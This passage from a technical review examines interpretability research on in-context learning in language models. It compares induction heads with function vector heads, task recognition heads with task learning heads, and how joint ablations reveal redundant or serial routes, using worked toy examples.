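| InternLM2 20B, repetition | 3% | 88.1% | 72.5% | 61.2% | 84.1% |

Removing about 10 of Llama's 1,024 heads lowers its score on the repetition task by 31.6 points, roughly three quarters of the gain. Removing random heads lowers it by 5.4 points. Removing about 31 heads leaves the model close to guessing.

The blocked-pattern column is useful because it tests one thing that the heads do. In Llama, blocking the pattern causes most of the damage that removing the heads does. In InternLM, blocking it in 3% of the heads does far more damage than removing those heads. Crosbie and Shutova take this as a sign that the heads depend heavily on the pattern, but the masking could also be responsible. They block attention before the softmax, which increases the weight on all other tokens, so a blocked head may output something misleading,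 whereas a removed head outputs only its average.

Blocking the pattern doesn't separate copying from task recognition either. For the letter tasks, it stops the heads from attending to labels, colons and line breaks, but a head that works out the task from the demonstrations presumably also needs to attend to the labels.

The results on ordinary classification are less consistent. In Llama 3 8B, removing the top 1% of induction heads cut the gain from demonstrations by 63.8% on SUBJ, where the task is to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On SST-2 the cut was 113%, so accuracy with ten demonstrations fell below the zero-shot level. The exception was ETHOS, where removing induction heads did not reduce the gain considerably more than removing random ones. When the labels were "Foo" and "Bar", the model beat chance on only three of the datasets,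 and the same ablation lowered performance on these by around 20%.

Crosbie and Shutova call induction heads "a fundamental mechanism" of in-context learning. They also point out that disabling one part of a model can't show whether it is the only part that matters.

### Both kinds of head in the same models

Yin and Steinhardt put the two kinds of head through the same ablations in 12 models: seven Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. They score induction on a sequence of 50 random tokens $r_1 \dots r_{50}$ followed by a repeat $r'_1 \dots r'_{50}$. If $a_{r'_i\to r_{i+1}}$ is the attention from a repeated token to the token that came next the first time, then

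$$S_I(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a_{r'_i\to r_{i+1}},$$

which they average over 1,000 sequences and divide by the head's total attention, so that it lies between 0 and 1.

They then compare the top 2% of heads on each measure. The two groups have no heads in common in seven of the 12 models and share 5 to 15% in the other five. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the two kinds are mostly distinct. The figures are weaker evidence for this than they look, because two random groups of this size would share only 2% of their members on average. Finding no overlap also means very little in the small models, since the top 2% of Pythia 70M's 48 heads is a single head.

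The rankings of heads by induction score and by function vector score are clearly related. In most of the models, the top function vector heads are at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads are at about the same percentile for function vector score. Function vector heads tend to be in slightly later layers than induction heads.

Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of heads, starting from the top of each ranking. They measured accuracy on the 19 tasks not used for scoring, with ten demonstrations and 100 prompts per task. Removing function vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in the larger models, and removing induction heads reduced it more than removing random heads. The effects of removing function vector heads and induction heads became more similar as more heads were removed.

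The correlation between the scores can explain why. If a typical function vector head is at the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, then removing the top 10% of heads by that score also removes many of the top function vector heads.

### Sparing the other kind

To deal with the overlap between the two types of head, Yin and Steinhardt introduced ablation with exclusion. When they remove induction heads, they skip any that are also in the top 2% by function vector score and replace them with the next heads in the induction ranking, so the number removed stays the same. When they remove function vector heads, they skip those in the top 2% by induction score.

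With heads that had both properties excluded, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters reduced few-shot accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still caused a large drop. In Pythia 70M, removing either kind had similar effects. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that few-shot learning depends primarily on function vector heads, and that earlier studies attributed to induction heads the effects of heads with both properties.

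Induction heads and function vector heads kept the same ranking when the researchers replaced an ablated head's output with zeros or another head's output instead of the mean. They also ablated random heads from particular layers to test whether function vector heads matter more only because of the layers they are in.

The comparison with random heads probably understates the importance of induction heads a little. Pythia 6.9B has 1,024 heads, and the exclusion protects 20 of them. A random 20% of all heads would include about four of those 20, while the induction ablation includes none. Yin and Steinhardt describe their control only as randomly sampled heads. If they sampled from all heads, then removing induction heads did as much damage as removing random ones, even though only the random set included protected heads. Induction heads may therefore matter somewhat more than other heads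 outside the protected group. The problem is small when an experimenter removes only a few per cent of heads. A better control would protect the same 20 heads. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) takes a similar precaution in its ablations of induction heads, drawing its random heads only from outside the top 300 for induction.

Exclusion also doesn't fully separate the two kinds of head. In the seven models where the top groups don't overlap, it leaves the top 2% of function vector heads unchanged, and these heads still have higher induction scores than most heads in the model. Yin and Steinhardt describe them as having no significant induction scores. That may be right, because most heads score so low that even a 90th-percentile score could be small. But the ablation can't show that induction plays no part in what these heads do.

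Heads that do both jobs cause a further difficulty. If a head is in the top 2% on both measures, both ablations leave it intact, so neither measures its contribution. A protected function vector head might also find relevant demonstrations by matching before it writes task information. The model would then still be using induction, in a head that the experiment classes as a function vector head. The result therefore supports the narrower claim that the model can do these tasks without heads that do induction and little else, as long as the top function vector heads remain.

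### An uneven contest

The two rankings also come from very different tests. The function vector score measures how intervening on a head in few-shot prompts affects the right answer. The induction score measures a head's attention on random tokens, with no task and no check that the head affects the output. Because the ablation measures few-shot accuracy, the ranking based on few-shot answers is very likely to do better.

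Using different tasks for scoring and ablation prevents a head from being selected just because it suits the ablation tasks. But a head that helps with few-shot tasks in general still has an advantage, because it will score well whatever it computes.

The comparison still isn't circular, because the function vector score measures how much one head can repair a broken prompt, while the ablation measures how much removing many heads hurts performance on a good prompt. The two measures can disagree. Llama 2 7B has very low function vector scores, and across the 12 models the scores show no clear trend with size, even though function vector heads become more important relative to induction heads in the larger models. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that head size and other architectural differences affect the scores.

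A head can get a good function vector score without writing anything about the task. As an invented example, suppose that the rest of the model favours "positive" by 2 logits on the sentiment prompt, and that an induction head adds 2 logits to whichever label it copies. With shuffled labels, it copies the right one half of the time. The model gives "positive" a probability of 98% when the head copies the right label and 50% when it copies the wrong one, which averages 74%. If the head's output is then replaced with its average on correct prompts, half with good reviews and half with bad ones, the replacement favours neither label and the probability of "positive" is 88%. The head scores 0.14 because the replacement removed the noise it was adding.

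This could happen only where labels repeat, as in classification, and it is unclear how much it affects the real scores. Inserting a function vector avoids the problem, because it adds to the stream without removing anything. But the problem may be one reason the two scores are correlated.

Conversely, the induction score may miss heads that matter. The circuit that Cho and colleagues propose needs heads that match reviews by meaning. Yin and Steinhardt would not count such a head as an induction head if it were poor at matching identical random tokens. Olsson and colleagues give some evidence that the two abilities go together. One of their induction heads, in a model of 13 billion parameters, was tested on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. From the colons,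 it put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. They chose this as one of three examples to illustrate what such heads can do, so it is weak evidence of how common they are.

A fairer comparison would choose induction heads and function vector heads by the same sort of test. For example, on the tasks reserved for scoring, an experimenter could block each head's attention to the tokens that induction would select, then rank induction heads by how much accuracy drops.

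### Tasks that reward copying

Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why earlier work reached a different conclusion: it used token loss, it did not account for the correlation between the two kinds of head, and it often studied small models. Token loss and model size can explain the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues, but not the one with Crosbie and Shutova, who measured few-shot accuracy in models of 8 and 20 billion parameters. The remaining reason, the correlation, may fully explain that disagreement if the top induction heads of Llama 3 8B include some important function vector heads.

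However, the tasks also differ. Crosbie and Shutova used only classification, where the right answer is normally one of the labels in the prompt, and in their pattern tasks the labels are arbitrary. Copying the label from a similar demonstration therefore works very well. Most of the 19 tasks in the other study come from Todd and colleagues' collection, which also includes translation and changes of capitalisation. In translation, as with countries and capitals, the right answer is usually not in the prompt. An average over these tasks will favour function vector heads even if induction heads account for most of the performance on a few of them.

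Other work on artificial patterns also finds a large role for induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all the induction heads from models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters that were predicting synthetic token sequences. The two smaller models fell to chance. The largest stayed above chance but did much worse, while removing the same number of other heads did little harm.

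Function vector heads vary with the task too. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) looked for them in state space models, which carry a running summary of the text instead of using attention, and in hybrids of the two. The same few heads repeatedly scored highly on tasks that draw on knowledge in the weights, while scores were more spread out on tasks that depend on understanding the given text. In most models, the top heads for the two types of task didn't necessarily overlap. If ordinary transformers behave the same way, an average score over many tasks will favour heads that serve the knowledge tasks.

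The next experiment to run is ablation with exclusion on the letter and word patterns in Llama 3 8B. If sparing the top function vector heads also preserves performance there, the correlation explains the disagreement. If performance still falls to 50 or 60%, which kind of head dominates depends on the task.

### The opposite result on token loss

Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations with exclusion, this time measuring the token-loss difference, averaged over 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large collection of training text. By this measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters. The gap narrowed as the models got larger.

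This is good evidence that the two measures capture different things, and it explains how Olsson and colleagues could have been right about token loss even though their conclusion doesn't carry over to few-shot prompts. Ordinary text probably favours induction because names and phrases recur frequently in a long text, so copying what followed them last time is useful, whereas there is often no single task to identify.

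The smallest models fit this account less well. Below 160 million parameters, neither kind of ablation affected token loss much more than removing random heads did. Yet Olsson and colleagues found their clearest effects in very small models. The studies differ in their models, in the output they substitute for a removed head, and in whether they remove heads singly or in groups. Exclusion could also matter, because protecting even one or two heads from ablation spares a noticeable share of the heads in such a small model.

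### Which kind appears first

Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads through eight training checkpoints in seven Pythia models. Induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their scores quickly level off. Function vector heads appear at around step 16,000, and their scores rise slowly until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy starts to improve at about the time induction heads appear and keeps rising.

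The early improvement in few-shot accuracy is hard to reconcile with any simple claim that function vector heads drive in-context learning, because almost none exist at step 1,000. Something else must cause it, and induction heads are the natural candidate. This evidence is still correlational, since there are only eight checkpoints and many other things change at the same time. Experiments that intervene on training can test the explanation more directly.

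Many of the heads that finish training with high function vector scores have high induction scores earlier in training, which then decline. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a head change from a high function vector score to a high induction score. They offer two conjectures to explain this pattern and favour one of them.

One hypothesis is that induction heads are an early version of function vector heads. On this account, the model learns induction sooner because it is simpler, and some heads later switch to a more effective mechanism. This fits the evidence that induction heads appear first and that some become function vector heads, while the reverse doesn't happen. It doesn't explain why some function vector heads have low induction scores throughout training.

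The second conjecture is that function vector heads combine induction with some other mechanism. On this view, they still perform induction, but their induction scores fall because their attention has to serve several purposes. Yin and Steinhardt object that removing function vector heads that lack significant induction scores still does a lot of damage to in-context learning, which it shouldn't do if the combination were essential. This objection fails if the removed heads still do a fair amount of induction despite their low scores.

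Some heads don't seem to fit neatly into either category. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts where every sum is one too high, so the model has to learn to add 1 to the true answer. It found heads that write this "+1" at the equals sign, in a circuit built much like an induction circuit, except that it passes on a function instead of a token. These heads do what one might expect of function vector heads, but the two sets don't overlap. Similar circuits turned up in Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. A model could therefore use induction to infer the task, and a score based on copying tokens would not detect it.

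### Grown and looped models

In October 2026, Kapl, Maile and colleagues repeated the exclusion experiment in models they had trained themselves. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* compares three ways of building a deep model. A dense model has all its layers from the start. A grown model starts with four layers, and the experimenters repeatedly duplicate a block from the middle and then let the copies train separately. A looped model runs its input through the same block of layers more than once. The main comparison uses a 36-layer design with 3 billion parameters in its dense form, and all three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

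The main pattern held in the dense, grown and looped models. Removing function vector heads reduced few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads had the larger effect on the token-loss difference. Removing a large share of the induction heads lowered both measures further in the grown and looped models than in the dense one. For function vector heads, there was no consistent difference between the designs across model sizes.

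The grown model's history may explain this. The study traced ten of the model's 12 strongest induction heads back through the duplications to two heads in the original four-layer model. Both already did induction before the first duplication. Growing therefore copies an early mechanism into later layers, and the finished model has higher induction scores and lower function vector scores than the dense one. In the looped model, strong induction heads recur each time the input passes through the shared block.

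The strongest function vector heads in the grown model come from different heads in the original model, and half of them come from two heads in the next layer. If those two behaved like induction heads early in training, that would support Yin and Steinhardt's first conjecture; otherwise, induction heads and function vector heads developed separately in this model.

The two measures of in-context learning also track each other poorly in this study. Over training, few-shot performance rises in every model while the token-loss difference falls, because the models improve more on early tokens than on late ones. The effect of ablation also depends on position in the text. With 9% of heads removed, the harm from losing function vector heads soon levels off, while the harm from losing induction heads keeps growing along the text. Losing induction heads eventually does more harm in the grown and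 looped models, but in the dense model losing function vector heads is worse at every position.

The replication is a useful check on the original result, but not a fully independent one. It ranks the heads with the same two kinds of score, so the comparison is uneven in the same way. Its few-shot ablation may favor function vector heads further, because it replaces the heads' outputs only at the last position of the prompt, where the function vector score measures a head's effect, and at the tokens the model then generates. This leaves intact anything an induction head does earlier in the prompt, such as helping to move information about a text to its label token. The token-loss ablation, in which removing induction heads has the larger effect, replaces outputs at every position.

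Each model was also trained only once, so some of the differences between the three designs could be due to chance. The grown and looped models relied more on induction heads when the experimenters removed many heads than when they removed few. Removing 20% of the heads in the 3-billion-parameter design means removing 115 of 576, and most of those are far down the induction ranking.

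## Heads that do different parts of the same job

The comparison between induction heads and function vector heads treats them as alternative mechanisms for the same job, but two sets of heads can also each do part of one computation. Removing either set then ruins the answer, as in the AND case from the toy example. Neither set can replace the other, because neither can produce the answer alone.

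Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, argue for a split of this kind between task recognition and task learning. They take the distinction from Pan and colleagues (2023), who changed the labels in demonstrations and measured how much accuracy remained. Task recognition means working out which labels are allowed, which on the sentiment prompt are "positive" and "negative". Task learning means working out which of those labels fits the query.

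### Scoring heads for recognition and learning

Both scores start from a head's output $a$ at the final colon. As before, $u_y$ is the output layer's vector for label $y$. Let $P$ be the projection onto the space that the label vectors span, $Y$ the set of labels and $y^*$ the right one. Then

$$\text{recognition}(a) = \lVert Pa\rVert, \qquad \text{learning}(a) = \frac{\frac{1}{|Y|-1}\sum_{y\neq y^*} a\cdot(u_{y^*}-u_y)}{\lVert Pa\rVert}.$$

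A head's recognition score is the length of the part of its output that lies in the label space. Its learning score is how far the head raises the right label above the average wrong one, divided by the recognition score. Yang and colleagues add up each head's scores over prompts for 50 queries per dataset, then rank the heads.

Suppose the stream has three dimensions, with $u_{\text{positive}} = (1,0,0)$ and $u_{\text{negative}} = (0,1,0)$. The third dimension raises the score of the word "the". The right answer is "positive".

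| What the head does | Output | Recognition | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises both labels equally | (3, 3, 0) | 4.24 | 0 |
| Separates the labels | (1, −1, 0) | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Raises both and separates them | (4, 2, 0) | 4.47 | 0.45 |
| Lowers both labels equally | (−3, −3, 0) | 4.24 | 0 |
| Almost ignores the labels | (0.01, −0.01, 5) | 0.01 | 1.41 |

The top two rows behave as intended, but the others show problems. The head with output (4, 2, 0) separates the labels by 2 logits, as much as (1, −1, 0) does, yet its learning score is less than a third as high because it also raises both labels. A head that does both jobs therefore tends to end up in the recognition group, so the formula partly explains why Yang and colleagues find little overlap between the two groups.

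The recognition score also ignores sign, so a head that suppresses both labels scores as high as one that promotes them. This could matter because *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) found supporting and opposing groups among candidate function vector heads in Pythia 410M, and their effects nearly cancelled when both groups were removed. The learning score ignores size, so a head with a tiny but consistent preference for the right label can reach the top of the ranking.

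### Two measures instead of one

A model could contain both the head (3, 3, 0) and the head (1, −1, 0), with its other parts adding 2 logits to "the" and none to the labels.

| Heads removed | "positive" | "negative" | "the" | Best word overall | Best of the two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 2 | "positive" | "positive" |
| Recognition head | 1 | −1 | 2 | "the" | "positive" |
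| Learning head | 3 | 3 | 2 | tie between the labels | tie |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 2 | "the" | tie |

The heads' outputs add up, but the answer needs both. Over many queries, the model would get nothing right without its recognition head and about half right without its learning head. However, if the experimenter compares only the two labels, removing the recognition head makes no difference.

This affects how to read the results for the three-step circuit, because Cho and colleagues compared only the labels with one another. The later study of denoising heads ranked the whole vocabulary, and Llama 3 8B's zero-shot accuracy was far lower there. Most of that gap presumably comes from failures to recognise the labels, which the label-only comparison rules out. The 57% share for the label-to-query connections therefore mainly reflects their role in choosing among labels, and they could matter more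 or less for recognising them.

Ranking the whole vocabulary brings recognition back in, but accuracy then mixes the two parts:

$$\text{accuracy} = P(\text{valid label})\times P(\text{right label}\mid\text{valid label}).$$

Two ablations can damage different abilities and still leave the same accuracy. Suppose each leaves accuracy at 45% (again with invented numbers). After one, the model might output a valid label half of the time, with 90% of those labels correct. After the other, it might output a valid label 90% of the time, with only half of those labels correct.

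Yang and colleagues therefore report both accuracy and the share of answers that are valid labels, whether or not they are correct. They tested six models with 3 to 34 billion parameters on seven classification datasets, including SST-2, TREC and RTE, with eight demonstrations per prompt. The main results are for Llama 3 8B, averaged over the datasets. Removing the top 3% of recognition heads, about 30 of 1,024, cut the share of valid answers from nearly 100% to about 20%. Accuracy can't exceed that share, so it collapsed too. Removing the top 3% of learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but the share of valid answers by only about 10%, so the model mostly still answered with a valid label but chose the wrong one more often. Guessing among the valid labels would give an average accuracy of 40.48% on these datasets.

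Ablating the recognition heads lowers accuracy more than ablating the learning heads, partly because a model that guesses between two labels is still right half the time, while a model that answers "the" is never right. Judged by accuracy alone, the recognition heads would look dominant and the learning heads would look like a weaker version of the same thing.

The control was a random 3% of heads from outside both groups. That is a weak match for the recognition heads, which sit at layer 26 of 32 on average and were chosen for having large outputs in the label space. Two changes to the prompts are more informative:

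- Scrambling the letters of the demonstration texts leaves the labels in place but gives the model nothing to learn from. Removing the learning heads then hardly mattered, while removing the recognition heads was still devastating.
- Replacing the label words with numbers had the opposite effect. Removing the recognition heads did little, while removing the learning heads did about as much damage as usual.

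The result with numbers is good evidence that removing the recognition heads doesn't just break the model. Some other heads must recognise "0" and "1", so the removed heads recognise particular kinds of label word. But they aren't limited to one dataset. In the Llama models, removing recognition heads chosen on SST-2 drove accuracy close to zero on RTE, where the labels are "true" and "false". The RTE template itself contains "True or false?", so the model needn't recognise these labels from the demonstrations.

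### Do the learning heads learn?

The learning heads attend mostly to the query, and the recognition heads attend more to the demonstrations' labels. A head that attends to "I would happily watch it again" and makes "positive" more likely could be doing direct decoding, without using the demonstrations. In that case, direct decoding, which the label-only comparison treats as a bypass, would complement the recognition heads when the model has to choose from its whole vocabulary.

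Yang and colleagues also swapped the labels in the demonstrations, so that good reviews were labeled "negative", and found that removing the learning heads raised accuracy. This result has opposite interpretations depending on which label counted as correct. If the swapped label was correct, the heads were pushing the model toward the ordinary label despite the demonstrations, and "learning" is the wrong name for them. If the ordinary label was correct, the heads were following the demonstrations. The paper describes the heads as capturing the original mapping, which suggests the first interpretation.

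But the result with numbers suggests that the learning heads do more than promote words like "positive", which wouldn't help when the answer is "1". They could also pass the class of the query to later heads. This is possible because, in Llama 3 8B, the top learning heads are at layer 17 on average, about nine layers before the top recognition heads.

Yang and colleagues followed the logits through the layers and found that the right label moves ahead of the wrong ones after only a few layers, while the labels as a group overtake the rest of the vocabulary much later. This order seems backwards, since one would expect a model to recognise a task before learning it. So the recognition heads don't prepare the input for the learning heads. The two kinds of head depend on each other only in that the final answer has to be both one of the labels and the right one.

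The study also averaged the heads' outputs over 50 few-shot prompts and added the resulting vectors to zero-shot runs. Vectors from recognition heads restored few-shot accuracy, which fits the idea that zero-shot prompts mostly lack recognition. Vectors from learning heads usually restored less of it, but this result is less informative because averaging cancels what such heads write. In the toy model, the learning head writes (1, −1, 0) for a good review and (−1, 1, 0) for a bad one, and these average to zero.

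### Another reading of the dispute over heads

Yang and colleagues suggest that induction heads mainly do recognition. In Llama 3 8B, the top 10% of induction heads rank on average at about the top 20% for recognition but only the top 50% for learning. Randomly chosen heads would also average 50%, so a head's induction score is almost useless for predicting whether it helps pick the right label. Removing induction heads had much the same effect as removing recognition heads, and most of the lost accuracy came from invalid answers.

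If this holds generally, part of the earlier dispute is about how much each test depends on recognition. Induction heads would look essential in a test where the model must limit its answers to a few label words, and less so where it has plenty of other information about which answers are allowed. This would also explain why many induction heads can matter even though, in the study by Cho and colleagues, more than half of them don't favour the right label.

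It may not settle the matter. The induction score here is the total attention from the final colon to all the label tokens, right or wrong, so a head that reads every label and writes them into the residual stream will score high on both induction and recognition. Crosbie and Shutova, like Yin and Steinhardt, instead scored heads on repeated random tokens, which could select different heads.

The "Foo" and "Bar" experiments also suggest that induction heads contribute to task learning. Without 3% of its induction heads, Llama 3 8B did little better on the repetition task than it does without demonstrations. Its score without demonstrations was about 50%, which is hard to explain for made-up labels unless the prompt named them or the scoring compared only those two. In either case, the ablation seems to have destroyed the model's ability to choose between the labels, which is task learning.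 Repeating the ablation with exclusion, and recording how often the model gives a valid label as well as how often it gives the right one, would show which part of the job each kind of head does.

### The same split inside one head

Sorting whole heads into two groups may also be too coarse. Gao and Gao swapped the two labels throughout a prompt, which reverses the right answer. In Qwen3-4B, they then gave the eight most selective label-reading heads either the keys or the values (the vectors that attention copies) from the swapped prompt. The values lowered the margin for the original answer by 2.16 nats, while the keys raised it by 0.56. When Gao and Gao instead changed the class of a demonstration's sentence, the keys lowered the margin by 0.55 nats and the values raised it by 0.10. So the same heads get the identity of the labels through their values and the information about which label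 fits through their keys, and removing such a head removes both.

Kim (2025), in *Task Schema and Binding*, finds a similar division but places the recognition part in late MLPs. Kim copied the output of a late MLP at the query from one prompt into another. The model kept on average 113.8% of the effect of its demonstrations when the source prompt came from the same category of task, and 0.9% when it came from a different category. To test specific associations, such as "Tim" with "basketball", Kim replaced the entire residual stream at the query, which transferred the answer 62% of the time.

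Kim calls this a double dissociation, but a double dissociation requires two interventions, each of which changes one ability and leaves the other intact. Replacing the whole stream also replaces what the earlier MLPs have written there, and the two success rates are measured differently. The result supports the idea that late MLPs carry information about the type of answer, but it doesn't establish that the two abilities have separate mechanisms.

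### Heads in series

Heads can also depend on each other in sequence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (September 2025) used random tokens arranged in chunks such as a b c, b c a and c b a, repeated in shuffled order. The token after c is a in the chunk b c a, but b in c b a. An induction head that attends to every token that has followed c will often retrieve the wrong one, so it needs information about which kind of chunk the current c is in.

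The study trained a simple classifier on each head's output to tell whether the current chunk was of the same kind as the previous one. A head counted as a context matching head if its classifier was more than 85% accurate. One of them, head 4 in layer 13 of Qwen2.5 1.5B, always attends to the token just before the current one. With this head zeroed, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick the ones from the right kind of chunk.

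This is better evidence that the heads work in series than a fall in accuracy would be, because the later head's behaviour changes when the earlier one is removed. It also shows that the dependence is partial. Induction normally relies on a head that looks one token back, so another head was probably still supplying the information needed for basic matching.

Zeroing all the context matching heads sharply reduced prediction accuracy in every model tested and made the induction heads worse at choosing the right context. Zeroing an equal number of random heads as a control, with a new draw for each of 32 sequences, did much less damage, and almost none in the 0.5-billion-parameter model. The control left out any head whose classifier was more than 55% accurate, so the test compares strong context matching heads with heads that carry almost no such information. The experimenters don't describe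 matching the two groups by layer, so layer differences could account for some of the gap.

Removing the induction heads also did severe damage, but the two groups can't be meaningfully ranked by damage, because the induction heads depend on the other group's output to select correctly. The tokens were random and had no labels, so it is unclear how much few-shot classification relies on the same heads.

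*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) proposes that heads work in series on tasks closer to ordinary few-shot ones. Some heads write words that describe the task, such as "capital city", and others write the answer, such as "Tokyo". It is still a hypothesis that the answer-writing heads use the task description to retrieve the right fact about Japan.

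### Choosing the label without stating the rule

The term "task learning" suggests that the model infers a rule from the demonstrations. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) tested whether models can state such a rule. Each of the 48 rules set limits on a few attributes, for example "the first is high and the fourth is low or medium". Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters saw 100 or 200 labelled examples, enough to single out one rule.

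The models predicted the label of new items with 67 to 83% accuracy. When Liu and colleagues applied the models' written rules to the same items, accuracy was only 50 to 63%. The models never identified exactly the right set of attributes, and typically listed about seven of the seven or eight as relevant. Telling them both which attributes mattered and which levels counted raised the share of fully correct rules to at least 81% for rules joined by "and" or "or".

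This October 2026 study removed no heads, and its "components" are parts of a rule, so it can't confirm or refute the division between recognition heads and learning heads. Recognition was presumably easy because there were two labels and each appeared many times, so nearly all of the accuracy above 50% would come from task learning. But the results complicate what "task learning" means, because a model could choose a label by comparing the query with similar examples, as the three-step circuit does, without representing the rule.

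Training can also produce the reverse. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B only to state rules of the form "at least $m$ of these conditions hold". It then stated 96% of new rules correctly, up from none, while its accuracy at predicting labels fell from 64% to 50%, which is chance. When trained on both tasks together, it stated 97% of new rules correctly and predicted labels with 98% accuracy.

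## Cutting routes together and running one route alone

A joint cut disables two routes at once, so it can reveal redundancy that single cuts miss. It can also show whether two sets of components are parts of one computation, as recognition heads and learning heads seem to be.

### The interaction between two cuts

Let $D$ be the accuracy lost from a cut. The interaction between routes A and B is

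$$I(A,B) = D(A\text{ and }B) - D(A) - D(B).$$

Gong and colleagues apply this formula to pairs of components, but they measure the change in the model's logits instead of lost accuracy. The formula requires four measurements of the model: intact, with A cut, with B cut, and with both cut. Rearranged as $[D(A\text{ and }B)-D(A)]-D(B)$, it gives how much more B matters once A is cut.

Suppose demonstrations add 30 points of accuracy, and A and B together provide all of them (the numbers are invented).

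| How A and B relate | Loss from cutting A | Loss from cutting B | Loss from cutting both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In series | 30 | 30 | 30 | −30 |
| Independent | 20 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Redundant | 2 | 1 | 30 | +27 |

In the series row, B works on what A produces, so once A is cut, cutting B as well doesn't reduce the gain any further. In the redundant row, either route can supply nearly the whole gain, so someone who cut only one route at a time would conclude that 27 of the 30 points came from somewhere else.

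Two routes can interact negatively even if neither feeds the other. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examines masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanks using the text on both sides. One first-layer head brings in the token to the left of the blank, and another brings in the token to the right. Neither head feeds the other, but later induction heads use both to find the matching place in the text. The losses from removing each first-layer head separately can add up to more than the model's whole induction score, because both removals disrupt the same copying step. If removing both heads together can't lose more than the whole score, the joint loss must be smaller than the sum of the separate losses, so the interaction is negative.

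Gong and colleagues removed the three main name-writing heads in GPT-2 small's name circuit together with eight backup heads, and the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the damage from removing each group alone. A positive interaction like this shows that one group can compensate for the loss of the other, but not whether both were active in the intact model.

An interaction of zero between two routes can also mislead if there is a third. Suppose any one of three routes can supply the whole gain. Every single cut costs nothing, every pair of cuts costs nothing, and all the pairwise interactions are zero, yet cutting all three costs 30 points. Gong and colleagues give the general formula, which for three routes is

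$$I(A,B,C) = D(ABC) - D(AB) - D(AC) - D(BC) + D(A) + D(B) + D(C).$$

Here it comes to +30. The number of possible combinations of cuts doubles with each extra route, so testing them all is impractical for more than a handful of routes.

### The same routes in different units

The choice of measure can make independent routes look redundant. Suppose two routes each independently add 3 logits to the margin of the right label over the wrong one on every query, and the rest of the model adds nothing to that margin.

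| Measure | Intact | One route cut | Both cut | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin in logits | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of the right label | 99.8% | 95.3% | 50% | +41 points |
| Log-probability of the right label | −0.002 | −0.049 | −0.693 | +0.60 nats |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 50% | +50 points |

Accuracy does worst because it changes only when a cut changes which label ranks first. Log-probability is usually the better measure, but it also fails here because it can't rise above zero, so the first cut barely lowers it when the model is confident. It works well only when the model gives the right answer a low probability, since it then changes by nearly as much as the margin does. The margin is the safest choice for this test, but it is imperfect because the model rescales the residual stream before the output layer. Removing one route can therefore change how much the other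 affects the output.

Floors distort the result in the opposite direction. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that Pythia 1B, an open model, ranks the right token first in only 4.05% of cases on a synthetic induction test. Removing eight heads that attend to the previous token lowers this to 0.00%. Removing a non-overlapping set of induction heads also lowers it to nearly zero. Removing both sets can't lower accuracy by more than 4.05 points, so the interaction must be about −4 points however the two sets are connected.

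The two sets probably work in series, since induction heads need the information that previous-token heads supply. But this conclusion is based on how the heads work, and the interaction adds no evidence for it. OLMoE, another of the models, has a further problem because removing a matched random set of heads lowered its score from 4.80% to 1.30%, so removing the chosen heads could not have lowered it much more.

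### A joint cut for the leftover gain

Llama 3 8B kept 7.68 of the 17.90 points it gained from demonstrations after Cho and colleagues cut every connection from the labels to the final colon. One bypass they suggest in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* is shortcut induction, in which the final colon copies results from earlier colons. An experimenter could test whether this explains the remaining gain by cutting the connections from the labels to the final colon and the connections between colons at the same time.

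Cutting each route alone lowered performance by 10.22 and 1.56 points, assuming the second figure comes from the same model. The loss from cutting both together could then be interpreted in four different ways.

| Joint loss | Interaction | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| About 10.2 points | −1.6 | The connections between colons help only through the label connections, perhaps by marking where each demonstration starts |
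| About 11.8 points | 0 | The connections between colons supply about 1.6 of the leftover 7.7 points, and the rest has another source |
| About 17.9 points | +6.1 | The whole leftover gain depends on the connections between colons |
| Well over 17.9 points | Over +6.1 | What remains of the demonstrations now misleads the model |

The last outcome isn't far-fetched, because cutting the demonstration texts from their colons already had that effect.

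With 3,072 test items, the experiment could detect an interaction of +6.1 points but probably not one of −1.6. Each accuracy has a sampling error of nearly 0.9 points. The interaction combines four accuracies, so its error would be about 1.7 points if their errors were independent. Running all four conditions on the same items should reduce the interaction's error, and the analysis should then compare the results item by item.

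The method of cutting matters more for joint cuts than for single ones. Suppose a head puts 60% of its attention on the labels and 30% on the earlier colons. Masking the labels before the softmax multiplies the remaining weights by 2.5, masking the colons multiplies them by 1.4, and masking both multiplies them by 10. The joint cut could therefore cause extra damage, and a large positive interaction, even if the two routes were independent. Zeroing the weights after the softmax without rescaling the rest avoids this. It would also help to run control cuts on unrelated pairs of connections that carry as much attention, to show how much interaction comes from damage alone.

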